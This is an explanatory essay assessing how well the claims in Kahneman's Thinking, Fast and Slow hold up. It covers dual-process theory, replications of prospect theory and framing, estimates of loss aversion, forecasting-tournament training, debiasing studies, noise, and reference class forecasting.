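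In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive ability correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer, but at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. This is at least partly compatible with Kahneman's account. He gives a chess master's instant recognition of a strong move as an example of System 1 thinking, and people who have done a lot of arithmetic may recognise the bat-and-ball problem in a similar way, perhaps because they made the effort years earlier at school.

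People who answer wrongly often have some sense that they are wrong, too. Most people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found that people who fell for this were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly, even under a deadline and with a second task to do.

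These results help fill a gap in Kahneman's account, which is how people know when to stop and think. He writes that people make more effort when they notice they are about to make an error. De Neys objects that if only slow thinking can produce the right answer, people would already have to be thinking slowly to notice that their quick answer conflicts with it. The difficulty disappears if both answers can come to mind quickly. A person who feels drawn to "boxer" and "technician" at once has a reason to hesitate. Bago and De Neys propose that the outcome depends on the relative strength of these intuitions. They keep the distinction between fast and slow thinking, but drop the idea that fast thinking makes the errors and slow thinking corrects them.

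### Whether the features go together

John Bargh, whose priming experiments Kahneman had relied on, is also a prominent critic of dividing thought into two types. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that the division assumes one type of process is unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and effortless, and the other type is the reverse. They say that nobody has shown that these four features are correlated, and that psychologists should abandon the division.

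*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, quotes the bat and ball as one of their examples. People think of 10 cents only when they intend to solve the problem, so the process is intentional. It is also uncontrollable, because they can't stop that answer from coming to mind.

Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues reply in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that the theory requires only one difference between the two types of thinking, which two of the co-authors, Evans and Stanovich, had identified five years earlier. Slow thinking needs working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it. Fast thinking doesn't need it and runs by itself once triggered. Speed, awareness and error often go along with this difference but don't define it. Stanovich had by then stopped using the names System 1 and System 2 because they wrongly suggest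 that the brain contains exactly two systems.

Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a defining feature predicts nothing if it correlates with no other feature, and that their opponents still routinely describe fast thinking as effortless and unconscious. Evans and Stanovich have the stronger argument on prediction. If slow thinking needs working memory, occupying it should make people reason less logically and rely more on their beliefs, and experiments on logical arguments found both effects.

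But Melnikoff and Bargh's criticism applies more strongly to the book, because Kahneman describes System 1 by a bundle of features. A reader can't safely infer that a judgement is careless because it was quick, or sound because it took effort. The two types of thinking may not need different mechanisms, either. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) instructed 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions greatly changed how long people took and how the decisions felt, yet a single model could account for both kinds of decision. Kahneman says that his sentences about what System 2 does are "a description, not an explanation".

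### What to do besides slowing down

The biases don't depend on how this dispute ends, because Kahneman and Tversky documented many of them more than two decades before Stanovich named the two systems in 1999. The theory's practical contribution is the prediction that people will make fewer errors when they have time and attention to spare.

That prediction is right, but the benefit of deliberation is modest. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave people a wide range of classic bias problems and limited how much some of them could deliberate. De Neys reports that accuracy fell from 62% to 52%, so most of the correct answers remained.

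Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong*, argue that deliberation is no "silver bullet". Telling people to stop and think helps only a little. Paying them even very large amounts for correct answers doesn't help much and sometimes makes them do worse. The people most prone to bias gain the least from thinking longer.

*Thinking in Vain* (2026), a study by Beucler's team, offers a reason. In a task like the one about boxers, the answers of 151 people fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide, but gives the stereotype far too much weight. Suppose the stereotype adds three points for "boxer" every second and the numbers add one for "technician". "Boxer" leads by two points after one second and by ten after five, so extra time only makes the person surer of the wrong answer. In a pooled analysis of 2,428 people, longer thinking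 did little to help the most biased people correct their errors. However, people in these experiments usually choose how long to think, so those who took longest may have found the problems hardest.

The evidence therefore gives reasonable support for not making important decisions in a hurry or while distracted, and much less for just spending longer on them. Extra time is more likely to help if people use it to consider something their first impression left out. For the event with the boxers, that means writing down roughly how many strong technicians there would be. Changing the numbers in a problem until the first answer looks absurd may also work, as it did when the bat and ball were closer in price. For problems that come up often, Beucler and De Neys recommend training people to have better intuitions.

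Kahneman's advice to learn which situations produce mistakes is still sensible, but "try harder" is too vague for someone who has recognised such a situation. A buyer who knows that the seller's opening price will influence her needs a specific step, such as writing down her own valuation before she hears the price.

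## Whether the findings on risky choice hold

Prospect theory, the subject of much of Part Four of Kahneman's book, doesn't depend on the two-system account, and neither do the biases in judgement. Kahneman and Tversky published the theory in 1979 and based it on choices between imaginary gambles. They challenged expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a value to each possible level of wealth, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome and picks the option with the highest total. Economists used expected utility both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of what people do. Prospect theory is only a description, so repeating the original choices with new participants tests it fairly directly.

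### How prospect theory values a gamble

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted formulas to this idea. The value function v gives the subjective value of gaining or losing x dollars:

- For a gain, v(x) = x^0.88.
- For a loss, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88.

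Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The loss aversion coefficient, usually written λ, is 2.25, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, more than five times its probability, while a 99% chance gets only 0.91.

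Suppose someone can toss a coin to win $150 or lose $100. On average the toss is worth $25, but prospect theory values it differently:

- The gain has a value of 150^0.88, or 82.2.
- The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −129.5.
- The 50% chance of winning has a weight of 0.421, and the 50% chance of losing has a weight of 0.454.
- The total is 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −24.

Refusing the toss has a value of zero, so the theory predicts a refusal.

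The numbers in the formulas are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and they fit even those students only roughly. The typical student wanted a prize of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, while the formulas imply about $274.

The students' answers about other gambles show the effect of the probability weights. The table gives the sure gain or loss that the median student considered equivalent to each gamble.

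| Gamble | Average outcome | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning $400 | +$4 | +$12 |
| 99% chance of winning $400 | +$396 | +$377 |
| 1% chance of losing $400 | −$4 | −$14 |
| 99% chance of losing $400 | −$396 | −$380 |

The students overvalued a small chance of a gain, and they accepted less money to make a near-certain gain certain. With losses they did the opposite. They would pay well over $4 to escape a small risk, but preferred a gamble they would almost certainly lose to a sure loss of, say, $390. The theory can therefore explain why one person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman found the full fourfold pattern in 22 of the 25 students.

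### The 1979 choices in 19 countries

One of the best-known problems in the 1979 article offered a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Most people took the sure 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, and most people preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory doesn't allow that switch, because dividing both probabilities by four reduces both expected utilities by the same proportion. The switch is an example of the certainty effect, the extra value people place on a guaranteed outcome.

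Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put 17 of the article's 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies and amounts (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2020). In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 problems (94%) gave the expected result, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems. The 94% is far above the 49% that SCORE found for psychology papers.

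The effects were usually weaker than in 1979, and 77% of those measured in individual countries were smaller than the originals. For example, when both prizes were unlikely, people split almost evenly between the 3,000 and the 4,000, whereas in 1979 they favoured the 4,000. The certainty effect still appeared because many more people chose the 3,000 when it was guaranteed.

The weakest result was the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risks when choosing between gains but take them when choosing between losses. It replicated in 73% of the tests across problems and countries, while the other five effects, including the extra weight on small probabilities, replicated in every country. The only comparison that failed in the pooled data tested reflection, but people in that test had no clear preference between the two gains, so there was no preference for losses to reverse. Kahneman's claim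 that people gamble to avoid losses is still reasonable as a general tendency, but it is less dependable than the certainty effect.

Ruggeri et al. also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of choices. That figure overstates the support for the theory. A pair of problems with two options each allows four combinations of answers, and prospect theory typically rules out only one, so random answers would fit it about 75% of the time. It is more informative to compare the 47% of answer pairs that fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory with the 9% that fitted neither.

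A result that holds for a group may still describe few of its members. Millroth and colleagues tested individuals for nine of prospect theory's paradoxes, and the most common number per person was only two. In Ruggeri et al.'s study it was five, possibly because the participants were better with numbers. *Replications will not help*, a commentary on that study, argues that repeating the paradoxes doesn't explain them and that the theory fails to account for differences between people. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't cast doubt on the group results. An insurer setting prices for thousands of customers can use those results with some confidence, but a financial adviser shouldn't assume that a given client fits the pattern.

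### The disease problem

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About three-quarters chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. The second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. About three-quarters of this group took the gamble.

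Psychologists call this a framing effect, because the description changed people's choices while the outcomes stayed the same. Prospect theory explains it by the curve of the value function. If the exponent of 0.88 applies to lives, saving 200 people has a value of 106, compared with 93 for a one-third chance of saving 600. For deaths, the curve makes the gamble more attractive, because the 400th death adds less to the loss than the first. Loss aversion isn't needed to explain the effect, since it multiplies the values of both options in the second version by the same amount.

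Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with 6,271 people in the first Many Labs project. The effect size was 0.60, about half the original 1.13, but the effect was significant in 86% of the 36 samples and varied between them no more than expected by chance. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* found an effect of 0.69, so the wording still affected people's choices during a real epidemic. In *Online panels in social science research*, 74% of Mechanical Turk workers chose the sure option when the problem mentioned lives saved, and 41% did when it mentioned deaths. The workers were randomly assigned a version, so at least about a third of them would have chosen differently if they had read the other one.

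The framing effect also appears in problems that don't involve a disease. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes an experiment that varied the probabilities and the stakes, and replaced human lives with money, animals or crops. The framing effect averaged about 26 percentage points. But one prediction of the 1992 theory failed. Under that theory, people overweight small probabilities, so the framing effect should reverse when the gamble has only a small chance of success. A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies found no reversal.

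Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is an error. The sentence "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both possible outcomes. When experimenters added that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. People may also take the wording as a hint that saving 200 is better than expected, much as calling a glass half full suggests that it was empty before.

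Kühberger's conclusion that framing effects don't show human irrationality goes a little too far. It can be sensible to take a hint from an expert's wording, but a health minister whose decision depends on which of two equivalent summaries an assistant happened to write still has a problem. Language also can't explain every effect of this type. In a 2002 experiment, starlings chose between a guaranteed four food pellets and an even chance of two or six. Their willingness to gamble depended on whether the experimenters had accustomed them to one pellet or seven, as a shifting reference point would predict.

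The minister can largely avoid the problem by requiring every option to state both how many people will live and how many will die. The disease problem gives much weaker support to the popular advice to stress losses when trying to persuade people. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses of persuasive messages found effects of only about 0.10, and results since then have been mixed.

### How much more losses count

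Kahneman regarded loss aversion as psychology's most important contribution to behavioural economics. Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is and whether it is a general feature of choice.

David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that much of the evidence for loss aversion shows only inertia. People who own a mug usually ask more to sell it than others will pay to buy it, and people usually turn down a coin toss that could win or lose them the same amount. In both cases they may do nothing simply because they see no good reason to act. In 2019, Eldad Yechiam went back to the early studies that researchers cite for loss aversion and found that people overweighted very large losses but often gave small ones about as much weight as gains.

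The 1992 experiment included a test whose result inertia can't easily explain, because both options were gambles and nobody could choose to do nothing. The first gamble was an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The second was an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger prize, and students said how large that prize would have to be to make the two gambles equally attractive. The median answer was $112, which means they wanted to win $62 more to make up for a possible loss that was $30 larger. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every outcome, which turned the losses into gains. Students now wanted only $29 more in the larger prize to make up for $30 less in the smaller one. This is good evidence that these students gave losses extra weight, although there were only 25 of them and the losses were imaginary.

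Kellen Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion in 2020 with five samples totalling 17,720 people. People who knew more about what they were choosing were less loss averse, but knowledge didn't eliminate the effect. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. The interval is narrow because it describes the average, and individual people and studies vary much more.

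Other ways of selecting and analysing studies give lower figures. A 2024 Healthcare Economist blog post, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion*, lists two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 33 studies of consumers' choices between brands and estimated λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. The other covered 17 studies of gambles with both gains and losses and estimated λ at 1.31.

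The choice of estimate for λ can change the theory's prediction. For the coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, the total is still clearly negative with a λ of 1.96. With a λ of 1.31, and the other numbers as they were in 1992, the total is just above zero, so the theory predicts that people will accept.

Estimates of loss aversion also depend on who is tested. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues tested representative samples of Americans with real money and found that about half were not loss averse, and many accepted gambles that would lose money on average. People with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be loss averse, which may explain why the effect seems so common among students. The link with cognitive ability is somewhat at odds with Mrkva's finding about knowledge. Many people are loss averse, particularly when the stakes are large, but the rule that losses hurt twice as much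 as equal gains is an average that doesn't hold for everyone.

### Whether complexity explains the patterns

Working out what a gamble is worth is hard, and some of the patterns may come from that difficulty rather than from people's feelings about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with riskless "mirrors" of gambles. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25, for example, is a guaranteed payment of 10% of $25, or $2.50. Since there is no risk involved, anyone who values it at $5 has made a mistake.

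People valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles, often with equally strong distortions. They seemed to overweight small probabilities and to be loss averse, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and no possible loss. Those who made these mistakes with mirrors were much more likely to show the same patterns with gambles. One simple explanation would be that people who are unsure of a value choose one too close to the middle of the range, so they overvalue 10% of $25 and undervalue 90% of it.

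In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the match between mirrors and gambles to a confusing design. They found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and that the match came from these participants. The same group chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replied that the critics had overestimated the confusion and relied too much on medians. In the full distribution of answers, even participants who passed the comprehension check tended to make errors in the direction prospect theory predicts.

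The dispute is still open, and other research suggests that complexity has more than one effect. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025) found that people undervalue options they consider complex, including in tasks about visual perception. That could help explain why people prefer a sure gain to a likely one. But it can't explain why the students in 1992 valued a 1% chance of $400 at $12, since caution about a complicated option should have lowered that value. A 2025 conference paper, *Analyzing the Impact of Choice Complexity on Risky Choices*, reports that complexity also changes how much weight people give to rare outcomes.

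Even if Oprea is right, the 1979 choices still replicate and prospect theory still predicts them, but the advice changes. Someone who pays $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400 may dislike the risk, in which case there is nothing to correct. If she has misjudged what the risk is worth, showing her that the average loss is $4 might change her mind.

### Rare events, described and experienced

In all these experiments, people read the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, they often have to learn them from experience, and then they tend to give rare events too little weight instead of too much. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

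In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed that people can choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description. Some participants read about a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points, and 48% of them took the gamble. Others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see how many points it gave before making one choice that counted. Only 20% of this group took the gamble.

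Much of the gap comes from small samples. Participants typically pressed the buttons about 15 times. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the 32 points, in which case they will naturally think the button worthless. In 2018 Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined more than 70,000 choices by about 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. A smaller gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied, so people may also use what they have seen differently from what they have read.

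The same thing happens with real dangers. Suppose a street has a 1% chance of flooding each year. After 20 years, 82% of such streets will never have flooded, and their residents may see little reason to buy insurance. Residents of the other 18% will have seen at least one flood in 20 years, which is at least five times the true rate. By the 1992 formula, a newcomer who has only read the 1% figure would give it a weight of about 4%. Most long-term residents will therefore underestimate the danger, while the newcomer will worry too much about it.

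Kahneman discusses the gap in his chapter on rare events, but a reader who remembers only that people overweight small probabilities will expect them to be more cautious about familiar hazards than they are. A run of safe years is weak evidence about a rare danger, so the residents would learn more from the flood records of a hundred similar streets than from their own memories. For a danger that has never happened anywhere, people have only descriptions to rely on.

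## Whether knowing about biases improves forecasts

Looking up the flood records of a hundred similar streets is good advice only if people who check records of similar cases make better forecasts. Replicating a bias can't establish that they do, because people who know about the bias may still have it, and it may cause only a small part of their errors.

A forecaster may correct for a bias she doesn't have. After reading that people are overconfident, she might move all her probabilities towards 50%, which would improve her forecasts if she was overconfident but make them worse if she wasn't. Advice about biases therefore needs its own tests, which compare the forecasts of people who received it with those of similar people who didn't.

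### How to score a forecast

Such tests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening, and so a 10% chance of not happening, scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

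- If it happens, she scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it doesn't, she scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

A forecaster does best on this measure by stating what she really believes. If she thinks an event has a 75% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. It worsens to 0.42 if she exaggerates to 90%, and to 0.5 if she claims to be certain. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses the term "strictly proper" for a scoring rule with this property.

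A forecaster's score also worsens if she corrects for overconfidence she doesn't have. If her 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, her average score on them is 0.18. Lowering them all to 70% worsens that average to 0.26.

### An hour of training

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which five university teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also used its thousands of volunteers to test ways of improving forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Participants forecast, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and they could change their forecasts until a question closed.

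The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training in probabilistic reasoning took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to avoid errors such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the average Brier scores over all four years for people who worked alone.

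| Tournament year | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The improvement was statistically significant every year but modest. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the correct outcome a 54% chance would score 0.42, and someone who always gave it 56% would score about 0.38. The improvement looks larger when compared with the differences between forecasters. The trained group's advantage was around half a standard deviation in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two, which is a good result for less than an hour of teaching. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself.

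These figures leave out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. The groups started the first year with an average of about 177 people each, so more trained than untrained people seem to have been excluded. If those people were poor forecasters, excluding them would make the training look more effective than it was. However, Mellers and colleagues analysed nearly everyone who started that year and still found that training helped.

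Working in teams helped more than training. In the second year, people working alone averaged 0.39 in the middle weeks of a question if untrained and 0.36 if trained. Untrained teams averaged 0.32 and trained teams 0.28. The "superforecasters" did best, at 0.19. They were the top 2% from the first year, and the researchers had put them together in elite teams. They made nearly eight forecasts per question, while others made one or two. The researchers chose them for their record, not at random, so the result doesn't show how much of their lead came from the elite teams and how much from talent and effort.

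Detecting these differences took many questions, because a good method can do badly on any one of them. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

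The volunteers were also unusual. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests to enter. The same training might be less effective for employees who did not want to take it.

### Which parts of the training helped

The experiment tested the training's several lessons as a package. To get evidence on the separate lessons, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters in the fourth year, whenever they explained a forecast, to tick the principles they had used. Forecasts explained by comparison classes (groups of similar past events) had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked nothing and 0.49 for the untrained group.

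Comparison classes were the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy when the analysis controlled for the others. The training's lessons on politics, such as knowing the main players and their preferences, had no such link as a group.

This is weaker evidence than the random assignment to training, because forecasters chose when to use each principle. Those who looked up comparison classes may have been more careful in other ways. Such links can also mislead. Forecasts with the box for another principle, "post-mortem analysis", ticked had a very poor score of 1.04, probably because people examine what went wrong after a bad forecast.

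A different course in the first year also casts some doubt on whether comparison classes are especially important. It taught people to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. Those who worked alone improved by 11%, about as much as those who learned probabilistic reasoning. When Mellers and colleagues included people in teams, they found a small advantage for probabilistic reasoning. Some of the benefit may come from any routine that makes people examine a question more thoroughly.

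The project provides the least evidence on whether knowing about biases helps. The original list of principles included "predictable biases", but the researchers had replaced that item by the third year, so forecasters in the fourth year had no box to tick for it. Chang and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests that simply telling people about biases is the cheapest kind of training and the least effective. Teaching them a procedure, such as looking for reasons why they might be wrong, works better.

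### Teaching people to resist a bias

Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases is weak, and that the project's training is a rare exception. Two studies led or co-written by the psychologist Carey Morewedge offer further evidence from training that focuses on biases.

In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), people either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Both covered three biases, including anchoring and judging by resemblance in one experiment. The video explained each bias and suggested ways to counter it. The game also had players make decisions, showed them how biased they had been, and gave them practice.

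Immediately after the training, the games had reduced each bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. Two or three months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. The improvement extended to types of problem that the training hadn't covered. However, the researchers measured bias on test questions, not the accuracy of forecasts. A person who has learned to ignore an arbitrary number may still not know enough to estimate how many babies are born in a day.

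People may also do well on a test because they know what it is testing. Kahneman doubted that training would help once nothing reminded people to look out for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* with 290 business students in Paris. The students played a detective game that taught them about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They also worked on a business case in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them it was related to the game.

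Each student acted as the head of a motor-racing team and decided whether to enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures at races without failures. Only a student who compared the two would see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Of the students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had.

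The text of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports that training reduced the likelihood of the wrong choice by 29%, but the percentages in the article imply a 19% reduction, which is the figure in the journal's abstract.

The result is promising but fragile. The students chose when to play the game, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The effect remained, though, when the researchers compared students who played within a day of the case. They hadn't preregistered the study, and the p-value was 0.022. Findings with evidence that weak have usually failed to replicate. The researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that the evidence comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

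It is also unclear whether the game improved the students' judgement or made them more cautious. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect. A better test would add a second case in which racing was the right choice. If training improves judgement, trained students should race more often there.

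Of the students who had played the game no more than 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played it six or seven weeks before. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the second group had only 57 people, so even if half the benefit had worn off by then, the study would probably have missed it.

### Less bias or less noise

Forecasting errors come from noise as well as bias. Noise is unwanted random variation, as when two forecasters with the same evidence give different probabilities, or one forecaster gives different answers on different days. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to estimate how much each contributed to the Good Judgment Project's results.

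In the example that explains the model, a researcher flips a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%.

- *Information:* A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip says 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. Her answers vary, but they vary with the outcome.
- *Bias:* A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high on average.
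- *Noise:* A forecaster who sees an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but her answers have no connection with the outcome.

The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each change removed, for forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
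| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

For people working alone, nearly nine-tenths of the gain from training came from reducing noise, even though the researchers had designed the training to reduce bias. Teamwork reduced both noise and bias.

Part of this surprise comes from how the model defines bias, which is only a tendency to put the probability of change too high or too low overall. Most groups put it too high, since the status quo changed on only about 19% of questions. The model treats overconfidence as noise, because someone who says 95% and 5% when she should say 80% and 20% errs in both directions, and her errors cancel out on average. Kahneman would call that a bias, and Mellers and colleagues found that training reduced it, so the training may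 have corrected a bias that the model counts as noise.

Comparison classes could also reduce noise in the narrower sense of disagreement between forecasters. Two forecasters who start from the same 20% base rate will probably give closer estimates than two who start from their own impressions.

Kahneman also came to put more weight on inconsistency. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* mentions that experts are inconsistent but is mostly about biases. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that random variation does as much damage as bias but gets far less attention, because nobody can see it in a single judgement. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, when the typical difference was 55%.

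The book's central formula splits the average squared error into bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose a company's cost forecasts are $10 million too low on average, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of $20 million. In millions of dollars, the mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Removing all the bias would reduce it to 400. Averaging four independent forecasts would halve the noise and reduce the error to 10² + 10² = 200.

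Averaging also has the practical advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which way the forecasts are wrong. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues confirmed with the tournament forecasts that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*). It does little to correct an error that everyone shares.

### The planning fallacy and the outside view

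In his book, Kahneman describes an error of this kind from the 1970s. He had persuaded Israel's education ministry that high schools needed a course on judgement and decision-making, and put together a team to write the textbook. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. All the estimates were between one and a half and two and a half years.

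He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum design, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but the ministry had lost interest by then and no school ever used the book.

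Kahneman and Tversky called this error the planning fallacy, the tendency to make plans that are close to the best case even when similar projects have gone much worse. It comes from taking the inside view, or forecasting from the details of the plan and the progress so far. Those details can be misleading even when they are accurate. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

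The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Using Fox's figures, the team would have forecast a 40% chance of failure and, if it succeeded, seven to ten years to finish. It should then have adjusted for its own strengths and weaknesses, which would have made the forecast slightly worse.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on planning, developed this idea into a formal method called reference class forecasting. Planners choose a class of similar projects, find out how far those projects exceeded their budgets, and use that to correct their estimate. Kahneman cites a study of railway projects from 1969 to 1998, in which costs exceeded the estimates by 45% on average. More than 90% of the projects attracted fewer passengers than planners had predicted. A city that expects to spend $1 billion on a railway should therefore start from an estimate of about $1.45 billion.

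Planners' forecasts didn't improve over those three decades, although the failures were well known. That is good evidence that the outside view contains information planners neglect. It is weaker evidence that using the outside view makes budgets more accurate. Testing that would require comparing projects that used it with similar projects that didn't. A larger budget may also encourage a contractor to spend more. Some planners underestimate costs deliberately to get a project approved, and they need an independent check more than training about bias.

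Laboratory research also gives the method some support. Chang and colleagues report in their review that teaching people to forecast from reference classes reduces base-rate neglect more than warning them about the bias does.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the reference class. Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of base rates with the 2002 American claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the world's 194 countries had, or probably had, nuclear weapons, a rate of 4%. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the figure to 26 countries, or 13%. In the Middle East the figure was three countries out of 18, or 17%.

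A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, so one more armed country in the Middle East would have moved the rate from 17% to 22%. Iraq had also used such weapons before, unlike most countries in these classes, and a class defined by that fact would have hardly any other members. A planner who wants a particular answer can often find a class that gives it. The best protection is to choose the class before looking up the figures, or to report the rates for several classes. For Iraq, all three rates were so far below the near-certainty of the official assessment that the analysts should have rechecked it after seeing any one of them.

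### Kahneman's doubts about self-correction

Kahneman didn't expect readers to do much of this unaided. Near the end of the book he writes that his own intuition was still about as prone to overconfidence and the planning fallacy as before he studied them. He had mainly become better at recognising situations where he was likely to go wrong. Even that didn't always help. He had been studying errors of judgement for years when he heard Fox's figures, but he didn't abandon the textbook or change the plan.

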